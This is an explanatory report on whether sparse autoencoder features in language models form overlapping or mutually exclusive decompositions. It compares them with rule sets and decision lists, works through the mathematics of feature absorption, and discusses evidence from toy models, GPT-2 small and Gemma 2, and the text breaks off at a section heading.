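# Whether features recovered from neural networks form overlapping or exclusive decompositions

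## What would it mean for features to overlap or exclude one another?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. Researchers usually decompose the activity into parts, give each part a short description (such as "words that start with S"), and use the descriptions to explain or predict the network's behaviour. The descriptions are useful only if each one can be trusted on its own, because having to check thousands of other parts first would be little better than working from the raw numbers.

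The same problem arises in rule learning, an older branch of machine learning that uses if-then rules. A classifier's rules can form an unordered set, in which each rule should be true on its own, or an ordered list, in which a rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Most research on neural networks does not draw this comparison, but this report uses it because it gives plain names to a difference that the literature on features describes in several ways.

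### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, the list has 768 numbers, and we can picture it as an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked from the hypothesis that real networks are linear, in the sense that they represent features as directions in activation space and the directions of all the features present add up. For example, if a network represents both which word it is reading and that word's first letter, its activation for "short" includes one direction for "this is the word *short*"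 and another for "starts with S", each scaled by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues also hypothesized that real networks have a property they call decomposability, which holds when the meaning of a feature does not depend on the values of other features. They considered decomposability more important than linearity.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Networks seem to exploit this, which is called superposition. In one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Some directions must overlap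 when the number of represented features, r, exceeds the number of dimensions, m, a condition that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes as m < r. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature then looks like faint activity in the features it overlaps with. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time.

Two directions overlap geometrically when they are not perpendicular. The directions for "starts with S" and "is part of a chemical formula" might overlap in this sense even if no token ever had both properties. From here on, "overlap" instead means that two rules apply to the same input.

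### Sparse autoencoders, probes and circuits

Because of superposition, single neurons often respond to unrelated mixtures of things, and researchers need some other way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, consists of an encoder and a decoder:

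$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here x is the activation, and z holds one number for each latent, a latent being one learned unit of the SAE. The b terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most latents off. The decoder multiplies the number of each active latent by a fixed vector, its decoder direction, and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the loss

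$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on total latent activity, with λ setting the price. The average number of latents active at once, L0, is the usual measure of how sparse the result is. Gao and colleagues themselves favour a variant, TopK, that drops the charge and simply keeps the k largest latents for each token and zeroes the others.

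The loss doesn't measure meaning. Researchers hope each latent will come to stand for one feature, and they find out what it stands for afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which it is active. The dictionaries can be very large. In *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 parts, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes SAEs as the standard way to understand a language model's hidden states, with uses that include steering a model's behaviour, comparing models and tracing how a model arrives at an answer.

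A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one concept they have labelled in advance. To build a probe for "starts with S", they collect the activations of many words, mark which words start with S, and fit the direction that best separates the two groups. Researchers can then compare an SAE's features against the probe, since the probe doesn't depend on what the SAE learned.

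A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as naming the first letter of a word. The components can be the network's own parts or the latents of an SAE. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means removing or replacing its activity, and see how the output changes. Because an SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes the activation as the reconstruction plus an error term. It then sets the chosen latent to zero and leaves the error term unchanged, so that only that latent's contribution is removed.

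### Rules in a set and rules in a list

Rivest (1987) defined the ordered form in *Learning Decision Lists*. A decision list is a sequence of test-output pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ) in which the last test is always true. For an input x, the list returns the output paired with the first test that x passes. Rivest noted that one can think of such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come before the more general patterns.

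A decision list is compact because each rule applies only to cases that the earlier rules didn't match, but this also makes the later rules hard to read. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives the example of a list for medical diagnosis whose third rule predicts diabetes for patients who are 60 or older and have a body-mass score of at least 0.2. The rule applies only to patients who matched neither of the first two rules, so it also requires, without stating it, that the patient is not a smoker over 50 with a respiratory illness and is not at risk of depression. The paper proposes decision sets instead, whose rules have no "else" between them and can be read in any order.

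They tested the difference on 47 students in a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list, both learned from the same medical records. The students answered ten true-or-false questions and two that asked them to describe, in plain language, the patients with a given disease.

| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
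| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

The students could usually work out what a list implied for one patient, but they failed when they had to say what a rule meant in general, which is the task closer to labelling a feature. One of their most common mistakes with the lists was to forget the negations inherited from earlier rules, a mistake that only a list makes possible. Because the set and the list came from two different learning methods, they differed in content as well as form, and some of the gap may have nothing to do with order.

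In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) write the same classifier as a decision list and as a decision set. The list is "if x₁, positive; else if x₂, positive; else negative". The set has the rules "if x₁, positive", "if x₂, positive" and "if neither, negative". Both give the same answer for every input, but the x₂ rule covers every case of x₂ in the set and only those where x₁ is false in the list. The order is therefore a property of the description, not of the function. Similarly, a neural network could treat two properties as fully independent, and the tool used to decompose it could still produce a list-like description. The paper also proves that finding a minimal sufficient reason for a list's prediction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every list, although solvers coped well with lists of practical size.

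Rules written without "else" can still depend on their order. When two rules in a set apply to the same case and disagree, most methods follow the higher-ranked rule. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, argue that this implicitly brings the order back. Suppose a model predicts flu for a patient because of a fever, and a higher-ranked rule links blood in the stool to dysentery. A full explanation of the flu prediction then has to mention that the patient has no blood in the stool.

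Yang and van Leeuwen's later paper, *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024), uses flight delays to show how ranking rules can hide a condition. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, and another gives evening departures from large hubs a 35% chance. An evening flight leaving a large hub in winter snow satisfies both. If the snow rule ranks higher, the hub rule's 35% applies only when no higher-ranked overlapping rule does, but the printed rules show neither the ranking nor the overlap. Yang and van Leeuwen consider this harder to trace than an ordinary rule list, which shows the order.

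This criticism applies to the decision sets of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which settle conflicts in favour of the rule with the best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall). It is less clear how much harm this does, because their training method penalises overlap, and in their datasets the tie-breaker and the default label for uncovered cases were needed only 14% to 22% of the time. A set's rules may overlap little because they concern naturally separate groups of cases, or because each rule lists exceptions for cases that neighbouring rules cover.

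Yang and van Leeuwen count a rule as self-standing if its probability comes from all the cases that meet its condition, including those that other rules also cover. Even when one rule lies wholly inside another, and the narrow rule makes the prediction for the cases it covers, the broad rule keeps its original probability. They point out that recomputing that probability on only the remaining cases would implicitly add "and not the narrow condition" to the broad rule, making it a different rule.

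### One pair of rules written three ways

A narrow rule inside a broad one is the central case for SAEs. The standard example comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). The narrow rule is "the word is *short*" (that specific word, not any brief word), and the broad rule is "the word starts with S". Whenever the narrow rule holds, the broad one does too, so "short" is the child feature and "starts with S" is the parent. The pair can take three forms.

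| Form | Rules as written | Active on "short" | Active on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set | "is *short*"; "starts with S" | both rules | "starts with S" |
| List | "is *short*"; else "starts with S" | "is *short*" only | "starts with S" |
| Partition | "is *short*"; "starts with S and is not *short*" | "is *short*" only | "starts with S and is not *short*" |

The list and the partition give the same result for every word. The list expresses an exception through the order of its rules, while the partition states it in the text of the rule. *Directional Decision Lists* (Goessling and Kang, 2015) notes that every decision list divides the input space into disjoint regions and models interactions between its conditions without stating them. Any list can therefore be rewritten as a partition. The partition is longer, but its rules are safer to quote because each one includes its exceptions.

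The same three forms exist for latents. Let s and h be perpendicular unit vectors, where s is the direction for "starts with S" and h is the direction for "short", so that the activation of "short" is s + h. A set-like dictionary has latents with decoder directions s and h, and both are active on "short". A list-like dictionary has latents with decoder directions s and s + h, and only the second is active on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the list-like one uses one active latent instead of two, which training for sparsity favors. Chanin and colleagues found the list-like arrangement in the SAEs of real language models and named it absorption.

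The exception is stored in the encoder, which decides when a latent is active. The decoder only adds up the latents' contributions, and the order doesn't matter. Suppose the encoder of the "starts with S" latent takes the dot product of the activation with s − h, with no offsets. On "snake", whose activation contains s but not h, the response is 1. On "short", it is (s − h)·(s + h) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent is inactive. The −h term in the encoder weights therefore encodes "and is not *short*". A researcher who labels the latent from its active examples sees "snake", "silver" and "Sunday", writes "starts with S", and never sees "short", which would have shown that the label is incomplete. In a TopK dictionary, latents also depend on each other more directly, because a latent can be made inactive when enough others have larger values.

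The dictionary then works like a list, although it looks like a set, much as in the flight example. In rule learning, the ranking resolves conflicts between rules, since a patient gets one diagnosis. But "is *short*" and "starts with S" do not conflict, and a reconstruction can include both. If an SAE suppresses one of them, the cause must be how the SAE was trained.

### Three questions about a pair of features

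Words like "overlap" and "independent" hide three separate questions, and different experiments answer different ones.

Counting shows whether two latents are active on the same inputs. "Starts with S" and "ends with T" both hold for "short". "Starts with S" and "starts with T" never hold together, because a word has only one first letter, whatever dictionary of features is used. Each description is still complete without the other, so finding that two latents are never active together is not, by itself, evidence that either depends on the other.

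Do their effects on the output add up? Here one needs ablation. Chanin and colleagues score a model's first-letter answer by taking the output value for the correct letter and subtracting the average for the wrong ones. Write Δ(A) for the drop in that score when a researcher ablates latent A alone, and Δ(A,B) for the drop when both A and B go. The interaction is

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

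and additivity means that it is zero. Imagine two latents active on "short", either of which is enough for the later layers to produce the answer S. Ablating one changes almost nothing, and ablating both destroys the answer. The pair overlaps completely on this input and is far from additive. The decoder's sum guarantees that contributions to the reconstruction add, but the reconstruction then passes through many nonlinear layers, and nothing guarantees additivity at the far end.

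One latent excludes another on some inputs if an accurate description of the second needs an exception that names the first. Counting the inputs they share can't show whether an exception is needed, because even latents that often appear together may need one. For example, a latent for words beginning with "sh-" might be active alongside a "starts with S" latent on "shimmer" but replace it on "shop". Finding such exceptions requires an independent standard for when a latent should be active, which a probe can supply. If a probe for "starts with S" responds to "short" and the latent labelled "starts with S" does not, the label needs an exception.

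Exceptions can also come from the network itself. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, are among the few who describe SAE latents as rules. They trained SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and worked out which pairs of earlier and later tokens activate each latent. For instance, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They call a rule that suppresses an output an absence rule, and even in the first layer they found absence rules for more than a quarter of the latents. Their test was rough because it considered only the strongest token pair for each latent.

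An absence rule of this sort differs from the "starts with S" latent's failure to activate on "short". People in Montreal mostly speak French, so a model that makes an exception for the city has learned something true. "Short" does start with S, and the exception for it results only from how the dictionary divided the cases between two latents. Both kinds of exception make a label incomplete, and Friedman and colleagues observe that absence rules are hard to discover from the examples on which a latent is active. But only the exception for "short" is an artefact that a better dictionary might remove.

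### Readable on its own, stated formally

The nearest thing to a formal condition for set-like features comes from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*. They start from the limits of human memory. D latents form about D²/2 pairs, and larger groups are far more numerous still. For the GPT-2 dictionary they use as an example, with 25,000 latents, that comes to some 312 million pairs. If understanding one latent required knowing its interactions with the rest, nobody could read the dictionary. They therefore ask for independent additivity. Let z be the full vector of latent activations and zᵢ the same vector with every latent but the i-th set to zero. An explanation e is independently additive if

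$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

They want the explanation of the whole to be the sum of the explanations of the parts, whether one reads a latent as a result of the input or as a cause of the output.

The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. For vectors it is ordinary addition. For phrases it is closer to stringing adjectives together, as in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of a big blue bouncy ball. They note that any linear decoder satisfies the condition. Dictionaries arranged as trees, where a child latent can be active only if its parent is, also satisfy it, but the unit a reader can interpret on its own is then the whole tree.

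The condition is weak because linear decoders pass it so easily. The set-like dictionary with directions s and h passes, and so does the list-like one with s and s + h, because the reconstruction is a plain sum in both. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a similar example. A conventional SAE may represent birds with one latent and "generic animal" with another that is never active on birds. The decoder adds each latent's vector independently of the other, but the "generic animal" latent means "animal that is not a bird".

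The two dictionaries' explanations differ only when they are put into words. On "short", the labels of the set-like dictionary's active latents combine into "the word *short*, starts with S". The list-like dictionary has a single active latent, which anyone going by its examples would label "the word *short*". That explanation omits the first letter, although the vector still contains its direction. A researcher who relies on these labels and switches off the list-like dictionary's "starts with S" latent to delete first-letter information from the model will delete it for "snake" but not for "short".

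## Why does a penalty on active features favour exclusive ones?

If two dictionaries reconstruct every activation equally well, training favours the one whose latents are less active in total. When one feature occurs only when another does, the less active dictionary is the one whose latents for the two features are never active together.

### How much activity absorption saves

Chanin and colleagues prove this for a parent and a child whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1, like s ("starts with S") and h ("short") in the earlier example. They compare SAEs that differ only in a number δ, which runs from 0 (no absorption, the set-like dictionary) to 1 (full absorption, the list-like one).

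| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | s − δh | s |
| Child | h | h + δs |

On "snake", the parent latent has activity 1 and the child latent has activity 0. On "short", the child latent has activity 1 and the parent latent has activity (s − δh)·(s + h) = 1 − δ. The decoder then produces

$$(1-\delta)\,s + (h + \delta s) = s + h$$

The δ terms cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, which is lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent is inactive.

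The proof leaves out one detail. An SAE could reduce its activity charge without learning anything, by halving every latent's activity and doubling every decoder vector. Standard training therefore fixes the length of the decoder vectors at 1. The vector h + δs has length √(1 + δ²), and if we shrink it to length 1, the child latent's activity has to grow by the same factor. Let p be the share of inputs with the parent alone and q the share with both features. The expected activity per input is then

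$$C(\delta) = p + q\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, p is 20% and q is 5%. The sparsity penalty is 0.20 + 2(0.05) = 0.30 for separate latents and 0.20 + 1.414(0.05) = 0.271 for full absorption, about 10% less for the same reconstruction. The penalty falls continuously as δ goes from 0 to 1, so an SAE that starts with clean, separate latents can drift into absorption, with the loss falling at every step.

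The saving is proportional to q, so it is largest for common child features, and it requires the child to have its own latent. This may be why the exceptions look arbitrary to someone reading the parent latent, since they depend on which words happened to get latents, which has nothing to do with the letter S.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, extend the argument to features of any strength. If the parent has strength a and the child strength b, separate latents have a total activity of a + b. A single latent along the combined direction has an activity of √(a² + b²), which is smaller, just as the diagonal of a rectangle is shorter than two adjacent sides together. They also cover TopK SAEs, where using one latent instead of two frees a slot for reconstructing something else. Partial absorption saves nothing there, because a faintly active parent latent still occupies a slot. They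 trace the problem to the loss, which treats each input separately and so doesn't reward an SAE for using the same latent for the same feature across inputs.

### What a small SAE learns

Absorption provably lowers the loss, but that doesn't guarantee that training produces it. Chanin and colleagues tested whether it does on artificial data with four features, whose directions were mutually perpendicular in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature, on 100 million such inputs.

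When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did, still on 5% of all inputs, and changed nothing else. The SAE now learned the following.

| Latent | Active when | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is not | feature 0 |
| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |
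| 2 | feature 3 is present | feature 3 |
| 3 | feature 2 is present | feature 2 |

Features 2 and 3, which stayed independent, kept clean latents, though their numbers are swapped because the SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily. The condition for latent 0, "feature 0 and not feature 1", is the else-branch of a rule list: if feature 1 is present, add both directions; else, if feature 0 is present, add its direction. If the parent had more children, its latent would need an exception for each child with its own latent. As long as the children never occurred together, the order of those exceptions wouldn't matter, so the list would have only two levels, with the children above the parent.

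In this experiment, we know that the two features occur together in the data and that their directions add, so the exclusion comes entirely from the SAE.

### When absorption is only partial

The calculation above assumes that parent and child always have the same strength. A decoder vector can represent only one mixture of two directions, so a merged latent reconstructs the input exactly only when the features keep a fixed ratio. Jin and colleagues let strengths vary between inputs but hold the reconstruction equal, which a single merged direction generally cannot achieve. Chanin and colleagues relaxed the assumptions in two further experiments. In one, the parent's strength varied around 1. In the other, both strengths were fixed, but 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent.

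| Experiment | Parent strength | Child strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Varying strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Varying strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

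Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The numbers in the first experiment fit the formula above with δ at about 0.78. The child latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplies the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent is at full strength and 0.12 when it is at 0.90. When the parent is at 0.75, the child latent already supplies enough, so the parent latent is inactive. A δ below 1 makes sense here because latent activity cannot be negative, so the parent latent can add more of its direction but cannot remove any.

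In the second experiment, δ is about 0.32. Absorption now reduces accuracy, because when the child occurs alone, its latent still adds some of the parent's direction, about 0.3 of it by these figures. Training balances this error against the reduction in activity, so a larger penalty on activity should lead to fuller absorption.

A third experiment used a TopK variant that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, rather than for each input. The data had 12 features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the others independently on 15% of inputs. Absorption was again clear even though the loss had no penalty on activity, so the limit on active latents was enough to produce it.

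### Distortions with other causes

A latent can mix a parent and a child for reasons unrelated to sparsity. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines SAEs with fewer latents than there are features in the data. Squared error is then lower when the SAE reconstructs several features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly. For a single latent and a parent–child pair, the loss has one minimum, at a direction between s and s + h. The latent therefore represents "starts with S" with a little "short" mixed in. Adding latents should reduce hedging, whereas absorption requires the child to have its own latent.

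In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) look instead at where training can get stuck. They study partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot improve the loss as long as the same features activate the same latents. They prove that if an SAE can assign one latent to a family of sub-concepts, such as dog breeds, it can also give one breed, say border collies, its own latent and leave the remaining breeds to the family latent. They then connect such divisions to partial minima and show that partial minima are common.

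This argument shows that training could stop at an absorbed arrangement, but not that it usually does. If training were only getting stuck there, a better optimiser would help. But Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption has the lower loss for nested features, and in that case a better optimiser will find it more reliably.

### Which features can coexist

The toy models each examine one arrangement. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks what must be true of any optimal dictionary, without assuming how the data arose. Dorrell studies an idealised problem with the usual loss and unit-length decoder vectors, but no encoder. The activity of each latent on each input can be whatever non-negative number minimises the loss. At an optimum, no small change can lower the loss, which leads to a condition on every latent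 d:

$$-\cos\theta_d \in \mathrm{Conv}\left\{\frac{\bar z^{[i]}}{|\min_j \bar z^{[j]}|} \;:\; z_d^{[i]} = 0\right\}$$

On the left, cos θ_d lists the cosines of the angles between latent d's decoder direction and all the others. On the right, z̄ is the vector of latent activities on input i with each latent's average subtracted. The division, done separately for each latent, puts the activities on a common scale where an inactive latent has the value −1. Conv is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the listed points, which come only from inputs on which d is inactive.

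For two latents d and e that are sometimes inactive together, this only requires e to reach 1 − cos θ times its average activity on at least one input where d is inactive, where θ is the angle between their decoder directions. If the directions are perpendicular, e must reach its average. It normally does, because a latent that is inactive on most inputs has a low average and far exceeds it whenever it is active.

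A strict child latent, which is active only when its parent is, cannot meet the requirement unless both have the same decoder direction (cos θ = 1). For example, every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent has zero activation whenever a "dog" latent is inactive. Giving them the same direction would meet the requirement, but the directions would no longer distinguish labradors from dogs. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for all dogs and a latent for labradors with its own direction.

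The penalty favours exclusive features because a latent's activity cannot be negative. Lowering the "dog" latent's activity slightly wherever the "labrador" latent is active, and tilting the "labrador" decoder direction towards "dog" to compensate, reduces total activity. This is the first step of absorption. If the "labrador" latent were sometimes active while the "dog" latent was at zero, the same change would push the "dog" latent below zero on those inputs, and avoiding that would mean raising its activity everywhere. A strict child is active only when its parent is, so there are no such inputs and nothing offsets the reduction.

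Dorrell argues that splitting and absorption are two ways to resolve this instability. Splitting replaces a latent for "maths" with latents for "geometry", "topology" and other branches, which are treated as separate categories. Absorption keeps the broad latent but restricts it to cases the narrow ones don't cover. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with one extra category, "none of the others". Both turn a nested pair into exclusive latents, which pass the test easily. With the rates from the toy model, the absorbed "short" latent needs to reach only 0.29 times its average while the "starts with S" latent is inactive, and it reaches 20 times.

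The latents for independent features can also coexist and be active together, because each feature sometimes appears at full strength while the other is absent. "Starts with S" and "ends with T", for example, are roughly independent. Even strongly correlated features can have coexisting latents, provided each sometimes occurs at full strength without the other. So the theory predicts exclusion specifically for nested features in a dictionary of limited size, not for all features in an SAE.

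*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more optimistic result for rare features. It proves that an SAE with enough latents can recover the true features in the limit of extreme sparsity, provided no two feature directions point partly the same way. In that limit, almost every input with any active feature has only one. Nested features do not fit this case, because a child feature, however rare, is active only when its parent is too.

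Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient for clean latents. In the toy experiment where the child occurred alone 5% of the time, fully separate latents would pass the pairwise test, yet the trained SAE still showed partial absorption. Dorrell notes that even in the ideal problem, correlated features slightly tilt one another's decoder directions unless the activity penalty is vanishingly small. Real SAEs also have a simple encoder, which can't always produce the ideal activities.

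The same theory implies that an optimal dictionary can't keep a parent latent clean by leaving out the child. If it has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, the "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. *Feature Hedging* finds something similar with a single latent.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using web text. Roughly 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of a sample of 65,024 tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2% increased the total to 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again without a violation.

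The result is weaker than it looks, because a pair may need only one token on which the child is active and the parent is not to pass. A child that is almost never active without its parent can therefore still pass. The test also largely misses pairs like "short" and "starts with S", because a latent for a single ordinary word would rarely meet the frequency threshold of 0.2% of tokens. It does show that this SAE had no pair of common latents in which one was active only when the other was. Dorrell also tested sets of up to 100 latents jointly and found no violations on the web text, but that search covered only 25 target latents.

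Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to material unlike its training data. English Wikipedia produced no pairwise violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responded on English web text to foreign phrases such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it was active so often that a latent for words like "as" and "like" was never active without it, though the two were almost unrelated on the English text. In Python code, a latent that had responded to islands and beaches was active only when a latent for stray spaces was also active.

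Feeding the SAE activations from other layers had a similar effect. There were 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, 3 at layer 10 and none at layers 7 and 9. The text was the same, so the change must come from the activations. Whether one latent contains another therefore depends on the data as well as the dictionary. Two latents that are unrelated on English prose may be related on code.

### What happens when latents are plentiful

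An SAE penalised for active latents keeps a separate latent for each independent feature only when latents are scarce. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are either present or absent. An SAE can represent them with two latents, which are both active when both features are present. With a third latent, it can instead use one each for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", so that no more than one is active at a time. This exclusive version always has a lower L0, even if A and B are unrelated. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging SAEs by the number of bits needed to describe the activations instead. By that standard, a latent for the combination is worthwhile only if A and B occur together often enough.

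Dorrell considers what the sparsity objective favours when the number of latents is unlimited. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on the same input. By the same diagonal argument as before, a new latent pointing in the direction of that input could reconstruct it just as accurately with less activity. Such a latent can always be added, so an arrangement with one latent for each data point is globally optimal, and no input needs more than one active latent.

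Dorrell pictures the data as points seen from a centre set by the SAE's learned offset. Fewer latents may suffice because points in the same direction from the centre can share one, and points within a distance λ of the centre need none, where λ is the weight of the activity penalty. In one test on cross-shaped data, a dictionary with 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

Adding a latent to the dictionary can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on some input is longer than λ. At an optimum, the error has a component of exactly λ along the direction of every active latent. If two latents with different directions are active on the same input, the error must therefore be longer than λ, and it is at least 1.414λ if they are perpendicular. This means that adding latents can keep lowering the loss until every input activates at most one.

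No one trains an SAE anywhere near this size. The one Dorrell tested had fewer latents than the test sample had tokens. But the limit shows how the objective affects the solution as dictionaries grow, and the objective does not favour the network's own features at any size along the way. Dorrell concludes that a broad latent splitting in a larger dictionary is not good evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

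### A different use of the word "absorption"

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also derives an exact condition for absorption, but uses the word differently. Chanin and colleagues use it when a parent latent does not activate on some of its cases. In *HiPACE*, it means that a family of child features, such as apple, banana and pear, collapses into one shared "fruit" direction, and the dictionary loses the differences between them.

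In their model, each child's direction is v + αr, where v is the shared family direction, r is particular to that child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. Suppose k children are present at once. A dictionary with a latent for each child reconstructs the input perfectly and pays a price λ for each active latent, or λk. A dictionary with only the family latent pays λ once but loses what distinguishes the children, at a cost of α²k in squared error. The family latent is at least as cheap when

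$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With only one active child, the family latent is never favoured, because both dictionaries use a single latent and only the child's own latent gives a perfect reconstruction. "Short" normally has only one active child, since a token is only one word. The formula therefore doesn't predict when its "starts with S" latent will stop firing.

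In simulations, the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings, but this mostly confirms the algebra because the check compared the two strategies' losses directly. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 settings matched the prediction to within one step in the number of active latents allowed. They also found the predicted ordering of word families in SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For this they used a measure they developed after their preregistered one turned out to depend mainly on family size.

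The model also allows a dictionary whose latents overlap as rules in a rule set can, with one latent for "fruit" and others for what is particular to apples or pears. If such a dictionary uses more than one latent but fewer than k on an input, it has a lower loss than the lone family latent only when λ is below α², and a lower loss than the separate child latents only when λ is above α², so it never has the lowest loss of the three. However, in the four settings where the prediction failed, the trained SAEs kept a family latent alongside latents for the differences between the children.

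## How often do real features stay silent where they should fire?

In the toy experiments, researchers generated the inputs, so they knew which features each one contained. Nobody knows this for a real language model. To find out whether a latent is inactive where it should be active, researchers need a concept that is indisputably present or absent in each input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word.

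### The first-letter task

They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Each prompt gave a few solved examples (the first letter of "tartan" is T, the first letter of "mirth" is M) and then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. Every word was a single token of English letters, so the correct answer could be read from its spelling without human judgement. Gemma does well on this task even for long tokens, so its activations must contain information about the first letter.

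Chanin and colleagues trained 26 probes, one for each letter, on the model's activations at the word itself, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. One latent, or at most a couple, usually stood out, and a second way of choosing the latent gave nearly identical results.

Each latent was scored as a classifier on precision (the share of its activations that are correct), recall (the share of correct cases on which it is active), and F1, which combines the two. No SAE matched the probes' F1. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. On average, F1 was best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did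 best at the lowest L0.

The pressure towards sparsity probably explains the pattern. When few latents can be active at once, a "starts with S" latent tends to be active only where no narrower latent already supplies the S direction. It is then rarely active on other words, but it misses many S words. When many latents can be active, the broad latent can be active alongside the narrow ones, but it can also respond to words that only faintly resemble its concept.

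### The case of "short"

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 of 0.81 implies that it is active on at least 68% of those words. In a sample prompt with several S words, it was active on all of them except "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is, so it added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

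In the two-feature model of the previous section, a fully absorbing latent points halfway between s and h and has a cosine of 0.71 with s. The much lower cosine for latent 1085 suggests that it also represents many other properties of the word "short". Someone looking only at its direction could easily miss the S component.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses that component. When they ablated latent 1085 on "short", the first-letter score fell by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. They then removed the part of latent 1085 that lay along the probe direction and repeated the ablation, which no longer had a significant effect. The later layers therefore used the S component of latent 1085, and nothing else the latent represents, to name the letter.

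### Counting the cases

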